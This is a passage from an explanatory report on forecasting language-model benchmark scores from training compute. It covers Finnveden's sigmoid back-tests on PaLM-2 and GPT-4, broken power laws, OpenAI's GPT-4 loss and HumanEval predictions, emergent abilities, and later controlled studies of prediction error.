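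PaLM-2 followed in May 2023. Google did not disclose its size, but CNBC published leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which imply 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Finnveden didn't fully trust the leak, so he considered anything from 3.9 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. PaLM-2's average was slightly above the trend if the low figure was right and slightly below it if the high one was. With an input this uncertain, the check could only have exposed a large error. (Google had also reported scores with a single worked example per question, so Finnveden had to redraw the graph using the older models' scores under the same condition.)

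Across benchmark categories, PaLM-2 deviated from the curves in much the same way as PaLM. Finnveden suggested that this was because the GPT-3 models still dominated the fit and the two Google models were similar. If so, testing the extrapolations on PaLM-2 added little independent evidence to the test on PaLM.

### GPT-4 on four tests

For GPT-4, Finnveden used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and assumed that OpenAI had divided it between parameters and text in the best way. He fitted the curves to GPT-3 and PaLM, but only after GPT-4 was out, so this was a back-test. OpenAI had published results for just four of his benchmarks:

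| Benchmark | Score from guessing | Best earlier result from another developer | GPT-4 | GPT-4 relative to Finnveden's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science questions) | 25% | 85.2% | 96.3% | above |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 25% | 84.2% | 95.3% | on it |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 50% | 85.1% | 87.5% | below |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | about 0 | 70.8 | 80.9 | below |

The earlier results are for language models given a few worked examples and no special tuning. They averaged 81.3 across the four tests, and GPT-4 averaged 90.0, so a no-change forecast would have missed by 8.7 points. Finnveden judged GPT-4's average to be right on trend, which probably means that his curves did a good deal better. He gave no error figures, though, and the no-change forecast may have been more accurate on WinoGrande, where it missed by only 2.4 points. Any curve that predicted more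 than 89.9% on that test did worse.

The good average also depended on ARC. GPT-4 matched one of the other three curves and fell below two, so without ARC its average would have been below trend.

ARC is also the test where a change of format could have helped GPT-4 most. OpenAI showed GPT-4 all the answers and asked it to pick a letter, while many developers had the model rate each answer without seeing the others. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, gives the example of a question about which item has the greatest mass. One option is a puppy, which can't be judged without knowing whether the others include an elephant. Borchmann estimated that 31% of questions in ARC's harder set have this problem. When he showed the open model Llama 3.1 70B all the options together, its score rose from 64% to 93%. He did not test GPT-4, so the format is only a possible explanation for its lead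 over the curve, but the effect in Llama was large enough to account for a big one.

### How errors cancel in an average

A forecast of the average score across benchmarks can be accurate even when the forecasts for individual benchmarks are fairly poor. For example, if four forecasts miss by +10, 0, −5 and −5 points, the errors cancel and the predicted average is exactly right, although the individual forecasts are off by an average of five points.

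How much averaging helps depends on whether the errors are related. If forecasts for single tests typically miss by σ points, and r is the correlation between the errors on any two tests, the average of n tests typically misses by

σ × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With σ = 8 and unrelated errors (r = 0), the typical miss falls to 4 points for four tests and 1.8 points for 20. With r = 0.5, it is 6.3 points for four tests and 5.8 for 20, and adding more tests could never bring it below 5.7.

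Faulty answer keys and odd question formats mostly affect one benchmark at a time, so the errors they cause tend to cancel across several benchmarks. A wrong compute estimate or an unexpected improvement in training methods makes the forecasts for all benchmarks wrong in the same direction, and using several benchmarks could hardly reduce that error. Finnveden's compute estimates for PaLM-2 and GPT-4 were among his least reliable inputs.

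Averaging can work well when developers run their own experiments and know the compute exactly. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tests to within one percentage point, using smaller models that together took a twentieth of its training compute. They left out tests on which the small models did little better than chance, which made the task easier. But averages aren't always easier to predict. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), predictions for a 13-billion-parameter model were more accurate on some single tests, such as the trivia test TriviaQA, than on averages of several tests.

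### Why "on trend" was slightly disappointing

Finnveden had expected GPT-4 to do better than his curves predicted, because OpenAI had almost three years after GPT-3 to improve its algorithms and also fine-tuned the model. He concluded, as he had for PaLM, that GPT-4 might be slightly below trend.

The point about fine-tuning is weak, because OpenAI ran these four tests on the base model, as it did with MMLU. Better algorithms are a stronger reason, but scores this close to the maximum on four tests can hardly show whether GPT-4 benefited from them. In the comments, Finnveden estimated from his main graph, which covers all the benchmarks but leaves out PaLM-2 and GPT-4, that an average of 90% was about one order of magnitude of compute away and 95% about three. By that estimate, going from 90% to 95% takes about 100 times as much compute, so an improvement worth ten times the compute would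 add only two or three points in that range. That is less than the typical error of a four-test average in the example above, and a slightly wrong guess about a test's maximum could hide it completely.

One reader used the GPT-4 graph instead and concluded that 95% was less than two orders of magnitude of compute away. Finnveden preferred his main graph because it covered many more benchmarks. The two estimates differ by more than a factor of ten in compute, although the method is the same.

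In 2020, he doubted that 100 times GPT-3's compute would be enough for near-perfect scores. GPT-4 provides a rough check, since it used about 64 times GPT-3's compute. It came close to the maximum on ARC and HellaSwag but not on WinoGrande or DROP. He was somewhat too cautious about the first two, as he had warned he might be.

### Sigmoids or broken power laws?

Ethan Caballero, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that sigmoids do not extrapolate the performance of neural networks accurately. He recommended the formula that Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) had proposed in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. An ordinary power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A broken one consists of several straight stretches joined by smooth bends, or breaks. With one break, it is

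y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y could be the error rate on a test and x the training compute. The constant a is the error that remains however much compute is used, b sets the overall height, d is where the break occurs and f determines how gradual it is. The slope is c₀ well before the break and c₀ + c₁ well after it. If c₀ is 0.05 and c₁ is 0.25, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error, y − a, by 11% before the break and by half after it.

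Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four others on 20 sets of language results, holding out the results at the largest scales. It gave the best extrapolation in 75% of cases, while the next best formulas were each best in 10%. The four did not include Finnveden's sigmoid, although one can produce an S-shape.

Finnveden replied that his data were much too noisy to extend a line from the last few points. As a compromise, he suggested treating the upper half of each sigmoid as a separate stretch and fitting a power law only to scores above about 50%. That would make sense if a model's progress just above chance does little to predict how fast it will approach the maximum, which he found plausible. Caballero pointed him to the paper's procedure for choosing the number of breaks, which is to set aside the largest few models, fit versions with different numbers of breaks to the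 rest, and keep the version that best predicts the performance of the models set aside.

A law with one break is hard to fit to so few models. It has six constants, whereas Finnveden's sigmoid has two, and he had eight GPT-3 models and PaLM. Caballero and colleagues had fitted their law to seven of the same GPT-3 models to predict the eighth and largest. This worked on some tests, but they wrote that many others would need considerably more than seven points. They also found that a sharp break is almost undetectable beforehand. When they trained small models to add four-digit numbers, the break came at about 415 training examples, and they could extrapolate accurately only with results from at least 720. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed data from right around the break.

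Later comparisons have been less favourable to the broken law. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the same five formulas. The broken law was the best on curves that fall, rise and fall again, but the worst on 192 training curves of language models. Lee and colleagues also reused ten BIG-Bench curves from the 2022 comparison. Their errors for the other formulas match the earlier ones, but their typical error for the broken law was about 1.6%, compared with 0.7% in Caballero's own results. The data were the same, so the difference presumably comes from how each team fitted the law and chose its breaks.

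*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared the broken law with a sigmoid, using each model's true loss as the input to both. Over ten benchmarks, the average error was 3.5 points for the broken law and 3.6 for the sigmoid. The broken law did better on HellaSwag (2.9 against 4.0 points) and slightly worse on ARC's harder set and WinoGrande. Both had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models. Finnveden's exercise has this problem whichever curve he uses, because he extended a trend from GPT-3 to models built differently, either by other teams or by OpenAI years later.

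## OpenAI's predictions of GPT-4 from its own smaller models

A developer predicting its own model can avoid much of the trouble McAleese and Finnveden had in predicting other people's. Before a large run, it can train a series of small models the same way, measure how they improve with compute, and extend the curve. It can also choose a test it has kept out of the training text. In *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, McAleese wrote that OpenAI's predictions were probably more accurate than his because the company had full information about its models.

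OpenAI also made predictions so that it could check that GPT-4's training had worked. Trying out several training settings on a run that large was impractical, so OpenAI built software and training methods that were meant to behave predictably at every scale, then compared the final run with its predictions.

### Loss on OpenAI's own code

The first published prediction was for GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal codebase. The formula was

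L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, c is a floor like the 1.69 in the Chinchilla law, and a and b set the height and steepness of the curve. b is negative because loss falls as compute grows.

Each model in the fit used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right, that limit is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started and used no partial results from it. OpenAI describes the accuracy as high and shows GPT-4 on the fitted curve, but gives no figure for the error.

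The choice of test text matters because a model can do well on text it has memorised. In an OpenAI podcast quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that later model, a speaker explains that if the test text is too similar to the training text, a change that only helps a model memorise will seem to make it smarter. The speaker says OpenAI's best test text is its own private code, which the company knows is not on the internet.

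An accurate prediction over a factor of 10,000 can be consistent with the results of Mlodozeniec and Frei, whose equally good fits disagreed widely after a factor of 300. They compared the compute needed to reach a given loss, and loss changes so slowly with compute that a large disagreement about compute can be a small one about loss. Suppose one fit gives b = −0.05 and another gives b = −0.055. If compute grows by a factor of 10,000, the first predicts that the reducible part of the loss (everything above c) will fall to 63% of its starting value, and the second predicts 60%, so the two predictions would be close together on a graph. Yet under the second fit, a developer would need only 43% of the compute to reach the loss that the first fit predicts.

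Small differences in loss can also matter a lot. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on the test text that OpenAI uses now, so an error of 0.04 on that text would be half the difference between the two models. Without an error figure for the 2023 prediction, it is hard to say how much better that prediction was than a rough guess based on GPT-3.5.

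### Pass rates on HumanEval

The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model has to write a short Python function that passes a series of tests. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged the logarithms and found that the result roughly followed a power law:

−(mean of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

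Both α and k are positive constants. A mean log of −1 corresponds to a geometric mean pass rate of e^(−1), or 37%. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100%.

An invented test with two problems shows how this works:

| Compute | Pass rate, easy problem | Pass rate, hard problem | Ordinary average | Mean log | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
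| 1 | 50% | 0.5% | 25% | −3.00 | 5% |
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 43% | −1.61 | 20% |
| 100 | 90% | 20% | 55% | −0.86 | 42% |

The mean log for the second model is 0.54 times its size for the first, and multiplying by 0.54 again gives the third model's result. The measure also detects early progress on the hard problem. If each model tried that problem only once, the first two would probably fail, and an observer might conclude that nothing had changed, although the pass rate had risen tenfold.

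OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. It registered the predictions before training ended and says it used only information available before training began. OpenAI first published the predictions in March 2023, together with the results.

The method doesn't work on problems that a small model never solves, because the model's measured pass rate is then zero, which has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore needed problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, and it left out the 15 hardest, where a new ability would be most likely to appear.

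OpenAI sorted the other problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 25 problems. The published graph covers only the third-easiest group, for which OpenAI calls its predictions very accurate. It says its predictions for the other five were almost as good, the main exception being that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

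OpenAI doesn't explain that miss, but the formula may be partly the cause. Unlike the formula for loss, it has no constant for errors that never go away, so it predicts near-perfect results on easy problems. The logarithm also magnifies small misses near 100%. If the prediction is 99% and the result is 97%, the mean log is three times as large as predicted.

OpenAI published no forecast of GPT-4's headline HumanEval score, which was 67.0%. That score is the ordinary average pass rate over the whole test, including the 15 hardest problems. Even a perfect forecast of the mean log pass rate would not determine it. In the invented example, pass rates of 80% and 5% have a geometric mean of 20%, as do pass rates of 20% on both problems, but the ordinary averages are 43% and 20%. A forecast of no change from GPT-3.5's 48.1% would have missed by 19 points, but there is no OpenAI forecast to compare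 with it.

### Attempts by other researchers

Other researchers have had mixed results with similar methods. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) describes predictions of HumanEval pass rates for two series of models. The prediction for the whole test was less accurate for the second series, but it improved when the researchers made a separate estimate for each problem.

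*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) measures how such forecasts get worse as the compute gap between the fitted models and the target grows. The target was the largest model in the open Pythia family, with 12 billion parameters and about 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. The researchers fitted a scaling law relating the negative log pass rate to compute, using only models trained with less compute than the target, and repeated the fit with lower and lower compute limits. The forecasts were useful as long as the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With larger gaps, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

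OpenAI reports that it successfully predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. The choice of problems and OpenAI's close control over training may have helped. Scaling laws in general have a weaker record. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey by Li and colleagues (2025), which found that published estimates were hard to reproduce and that those based on small models were unreliable.

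### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI's own example of an ability that is hard to predict was Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks.

Each question in the task describes a bet and asks whether the person was right to take it. In one, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. On average the bet loses $46.70, so the right answer is no, even though he won. Before the question, the model sees ten worked examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose. The answers in them are correct, but they also fit the simpler rule of answering yes whenever the person won.

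The smallest models scored at about chance. Scores began to fall below chance at around 10^22 FLOP, apparently because the models could now pick up the simpler rule but did not calculate the odds. GPT-4 got nearly all the questions right.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reported an earlier reversal in Google's PaLM models, as OpenAI acknowledges. The last column below is a new calculation that extends a straight line through the two previous scores, with compute on a logarithmic scale.

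| PaLM model (parameters) | Training compute, FLOP | Hindsight Neglect score | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 46.7% | – |
| 8 billion | 3.7 × 10^22 | 20.0% | – |
| 62 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 44.8% | 9% |
| 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 88.3% | 71% |

Extrapolating scores on Hindsight Neglect is badly wrong until the data include the turn from falling to rising scores, after which it gets at least the direction right. The models in OpenAI's HumanEval fit used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's estimated compute, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is close to where scores on Hindsight Neglect start to fall. If OpenAI had used those models to predict this task, it would probably have expected GPT-4 to perform at chance or worse.

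Not every such trend reverses. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM on all 11 tasks and found that, as the models got larger, scores fell and then recovered on six, improved throughout on one, and kept getting worse on four. They suggest that medium-sized models do an easier task than the intended one and that large models can ignore the easier task, but they call this speculative and did not test it. DeepMind's and Anthropic's models showed no such recovery on Hindsight Neglect, although their largest models used less compute than the largest PaLM. McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4 before or after training it on human feedback, so scale may not be the only reason for its improvement.

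### How much of GPT-4's performance did OpenAI predict?

The loss prediction is strong evidence that a developer who controls the training recipe can forecast loss far beyond its small runs. OpenAI reported a close match even though the compute gap between its small runs and GPT-4 was much larger than the gap between PaLM, the largest model McAleese used, and GPT-4. Knowing the recipe seems to matter more than having data from models close to the target in compute.

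There is much less evidence that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's general performance. The report gives GPT-4's results on seven standard benchmarks and more than 30 exams and contests, but the only advance predictions it includes for these tests are for parts of HumanEval. OpenAI claims only to have predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, and since it chose which predictions to publish, readers can't tell whether it made others that failed.

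The exam results suggest that a broader forecast would have been hard. GPT-3.5 scored in about the bottom 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 in about the top 10%. On AP English Language, an exam for American high-school students, both models scored 2 out of 5. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, GPT-3.5 scored 36 out of 150 and GPT-4 scored 30. OpenAI could not have used a single curve for loss to predict which scores would rise, stay the same or fall. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had not been clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

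### GPT-4.5 and Llama 3

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training future large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. Its later public account of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is much less specific. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that OpenAI projects performance from all its earlier models and that GPT-4.5 performed as expected for the next order of magnitude (Kantrowitz 2025, *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*). He said this was also why the company had named it 4.5. When asked whether the returns to scale were tailing off, he said no.

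Chen didn't say what OpenAI had projected or on which tests, so his claim is hard to check. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found the model disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. Chen could still be right about the projection, because a model can have the loss its developer expected and still be worse than a competitor's at the work customers care about.

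Meta gave more detail about its forecast for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step method, like McAleese's. Meta first measured how much probability its small models assigned to the correct answers on ARC Challenge, the harder set of school science questions, and extrapolated that measure from training compute, instead of using loss on general text. It then converted the result into a test score with a sigmoid.

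For the first step, Meta trained models with up to 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25, a factor of 3,800, which Meta describes as four orders of magnitude. For the second step, it added its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. The extra models made the link between probability and score easier to estimate, but the estimate then combined models trained in two different ways, since Llama 2 had different training text and a different way of splitting it into tokens.

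Meta reports that the forecast was quite accurate and only slightly too low, but doesn't give the error in points. It published the forecast together with the model. It says the method can produce a forecast before training starts, but doesn't say when it made this one.

ARC Challenge scores were also easy to predict by 2024. GPT-4 had scored 96.3% the year before. The fine-tuned version of the largest Llama 3 model scored 96.9%, and the next largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored 94.8%. The testing conditions differed, so the comparison with GPT-4 is rough. Still, a guess that the largest Llama 3 model would match GPT-4 would have been off by less than a point, and a guess that it would match the 70-billion-parameter model would have been off by about two points.

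## Controlled experiments on predicting benchmark scores from training compute

Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's and Meta's tests of their own forecasts. Other researchers have trained families of smaller models, or tracked public models through training, and published their prediction errors. These experiments give a better idea of when benchmark scores follow a scaling law, but only for models far below the frontier.

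### Emergent abilities

Scaling laws are of little use for predicting emergent abilities, where the score stays at chance over a wide range of compute and then rises sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of examples from earlier experiments. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until training compute reached 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and four- or five-digit numbers required 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing.

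On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later scored above chance without the changes they had suggested. Neither extrapolating the flat trend nor relying on the developers' explanation would have predicted this improvement.

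Such graphs can make a change look more sudden than it was. The largest PaLM model used nearly nine times as much compute as the next largest, so the score could have risen gradually over that gap. Wei and colleagues also warn that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, since better training text can lower it.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Some of the jumps come from how tests are scored. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that emergent abilities might be a mirage. A measure that gives no credit for partly correct answers can jump while the model's underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

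Arithmetic is the easiest example. Suppose that an answer has five digits and that a model has the same chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is the fifth power of that number:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

The model improves by the same amount at each step, but its score hardly moves at first and then climbs steeply. A short test makes the early improvement even harder to see. With 100 questions, the weakest model has about a four in five chance of scoring zero, and an observer could not then distinguish it from a model that knew no arithmetic.

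Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found some support for it. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, small models assigned more probability to the right answers as they grew larger, even while their scores were still near chance. But Wei and colleagues could not use this to predict the scale at which scores would start to rise. The explanation also cannot fully account for emergence, because some emergent abilities appear on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and Word in Context, which have no long answers to get partly right.

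Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the explanation on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. They scored partly trained models by accuracy, by the probability of the correct choice, and by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. The last two give partial credit, yet all three stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved. Du and colleagues concluded that this loss threshold was real.

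*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes the middle position that the answer depends on the task. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that smoother measures remove some jumps but not all. One remaining source of jumps is chance in training. Among runs that differ only in their random seed, some can acquire an ability while others don't. The average over many such runs may rise gradually with scale even though each run either has the ability or lacks it. The average is therefore of little help in predicting the result of a single large run, which may be all a developer can afford.

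### How probability on the wrong answers blurs the link

Multiple-choice tests needed a different explanation, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) offered in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They broke the calculation of a score into steps and checked after each step how well the result still tracked training compute.

1. The model assigns a probability to the right answer, out of everything it could write next. This determines its loss on the question.
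2. The scorer ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 100%.
3. The model gets the mark if the right option has the highest probability.

The first step depends only on the probability the model gives the right answer, but every later step also depends on how it divides its probability among the wrong answers.

A hypothetical example with two four-option questions shows how much this can matter. On both questions, the larger model gives the right answer a probability of 30%, and the smaller model gives it 20%. The remaining probability is split between the wrong options and text that is not one of the options.

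| | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | Each other wrong answer | Right answer after rescaling | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, smaller model | 20% | 30% | 5% | 33% | 0 |
| Question 1, larger model | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| Question 2, smaller model | 20% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 1 |
| Question 2, larger model | 30% | 40% | 5% | 38% | 0 |

The loss falls from 1.61 to 1.20 on both questions, but both models score 50%. The larger model would have scored 100% if it had also spread its remaining probability evenly across the wrong answers on question 2, and 0% if it had favoured one wrong answer on both questions. Its loss would be the same in each case, so knowing the loss exactly is not enough to predict the score.

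Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five families of public models with up to 13 billion parameters, including versions saved partway through training. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the result of each step. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions after the first step. That share fell to 40% after the second step and fell further after the third. Using the Brier score didn't restore the correlation, because it also counts the probabilities of the wrong answers. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that smoother scoring did not remove the threshold.

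As models grew, they tended to give more probability to both the right and wrong options. But among questions with the same probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones could differ by several orders of magnitude.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not average out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the mark on a question only if one of them could become more probable than the right answer. They are right that a forecaster can't calculate the score from the right answers' probabilities alone. But their correlations are for single questions, and the total over a thousand questions could still follow a smooth curve if the mix of strong and weak wrong answers changes steadily as models grow. They did not try to forecast any scores and left modelling each wrong answer to future work.

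### Opposite findings on the same question

Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about whether benchmark scores are regular enough to forecast. Lourie and colleagues found a predictable trend on only 18 of 46 tasks and concluded that scaling laws for benchmarks are unreliable. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple predicted the scores of their larger models from training compute alone, with an average error of about two points.

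Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed results from Gadre's team rather than training their own models. They plotted task scores against loss and sorted the tasks by the shape of the curve. They then looked at ten tasks that another team had also used. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction as loss fell in the models from Gadre's team but followed a clean scaling law in the other team's models. The two teams had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the other team's models seemed to show no trend, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range.

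Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models and skipped the loss step. Their formula is

−ln Q = A/C^α

Here C is training compute, Q is the score on a scale from chance (0) to perfect (1), and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval is much the same, except that OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates instead of taking the logarithm of the average pass rate.

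The formula produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants. If α is 0.3, for example, ten times the compute halves −ln Q. A model that starts at 2.6% would reach 16%, 40%, 63%, 80% and 89% with successive tenfold increases in compute.

They fitted the formula to runs that used from 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. Errors ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school maths word problems). A broken power law with one break had an average error of 2.5 points. In a separate comparison, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points and two-step methods were off by 4.4 to 4.7.

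Krajewski and colleagues do not compare these errors with those of a no-change forecast, but the invented curve allows a rough comparison. On that curve, a model scoring 63% would reach 77% with 6.7 times the compute, so a no-change forecast would miss by 14 points. An error of two points is much smaller, though the advantage would shrink on a test where scores were already close to the maximum.

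| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | up to 6.9 billion parameters, from two other teams | up to 17 billion parameters, their own |
| Training compute | up to about 8 × 10^21 FLOP | up to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Score predicted from | loss on a chosen text | training compute |
| Tasks | 46 | 12 |
| Test of the law | shape of the curve through known results | error on larger models left out of the fit |
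| Result | 39% of tasks predictable | average error of 2.0 points |

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. The 46 tasks in the first study include many on which small models do little better than guess. Krajewski and colleagues used 12 popular benchmarks and excluded from each fit any run that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. They say that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. Gadre and colleagues had made a similar selection when they predicted the average over 17 tasks to within one point. Lourie's team used the same models as Gadre's and reached a more pessimistic conclusion, so the choice of tasks was enough to change the result.

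For their main forecasts, Krajewski and colleagues also kept the training recipe fixed, with one architecture, one mixture of web text, code and maths, and 20 training tokens per parameter. When they trained another series on web text alone, scores on code and maths stayed at chance, while scores on eight other benchmarks still followed the formula. So a law of this kind holds for only one mixture at a time. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on different texts by different teams, which is closer to what an outsider has to do.

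The studies also define success differently. Lourie and colleagues call a task predictable if its score follows a straight line after they transform the loss, and they put tasks with a sudden S-shaped rise in a separate group. In the other study, a score that rises in an S-shape can fit the formula perfectly. Some of the 28 tasks that failed Lourie and colleagues' test might therefore have passed the other study's test.

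Finally, Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by only a factor of 6.7, a range over which one would expect such a fit to work. *Small-Scale Experiments* estimated the same scaling law several times, each time from 128 different runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted laws extrapolated well over one order of magnitude, but not much further. They agreed near the data and diverged beyond it because each implied a different minimum loss.

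A developer can probably predict a test score to within a few points at several times the compute if the training recipe stays fixed and its small models already do clearly better than chance on that test. A prediction for a task picked without checking small-model performance is much less likely to be that accurate.

### Forecasting a run that has already started

Two methods from 2026 use the early part of a training run. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the rest of a model's benchmark scores from the first 20% of its run. The network's inputs are the scores so far, the compute used between them, and the probability the model currently gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. A conventional scaling law would use only the average loss on that text.

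Hu and colleagues trained the network on data from 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each evaluated on 66 tasks. They then tested it on other runs, including models with up to 12 billion parameters. Its average error over the 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic law, which is a sigmoid fitted separately to each task. When they withheld 13 of the tasks during training, the network still predicted scores on them more accurately than logistic laws fitted to those tasks.

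The comparison was not quite equal. The logistic law received the true loss at the point being predicted, which a real forecaster wouldn't know, while the network received the run's earlier scores instead. Those scores seem to have mattered most, because a version of the network without any information about loss achieved roughly 90% of the full network's improvement over the logistic law, and giving that version the average loss did not help.

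Some of these errors also look less impressive beside a naive baseline that always predicts the training runs' average score on that task. The table shows average errors in points for three of the ten main benchmarks, followed by the average over all ten.

| Benchmark | Always the average | Logistic law | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
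| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| All ten | 5.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

On MMLU and BoolQ, the logistic law was hardly better than the baseline even though it was given the true loss. The comparison doesn't test the network against the harder baseline of assuming that the score stays where it was after 20% of the run.

The network also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual scores, so they were close to the right width. When Hu and colleagues used the forecasts to pick the better of two runs, the network's forecasts were right 76.6% of the time and the logistic law's 63.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

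Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a better predictor of downstream performance than loss. They give a model a worked solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record how well the model predicts each token. One measure is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices. Different ways of weighting the tokens produce 80 of these proxy metrics. The idea is that a model too weak to solve a problem may still be able to predict the next step when given the earlier ones.

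To test this, they fitted curves to public checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They then predicted its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into the run. Across ten benchmarks, the typical error was 2.4 points with the proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.3 points with the proxy metrics, 9.4 with loss and 10.5 with compute.

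The proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on OpenBookQA they missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. The test covered only one run, with one final score for each benchmark. As described, it seems to use the proxy's measured value at the end of training, which a forecaster would also have to predict. In a separate test, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the proxies themselves over a factor of about four in compute, with an average error of 3% of their range.

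Their results are stronger for ranking than for predicting scores, and a ranking is enough for a developer choosing between two sets of training text. They used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which of two sets would produce the better billion-parameter model, and were right for more than 85% of pairs with about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Comparing the small models' benchmark scores directly took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

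### Forecasting from models that score near zero

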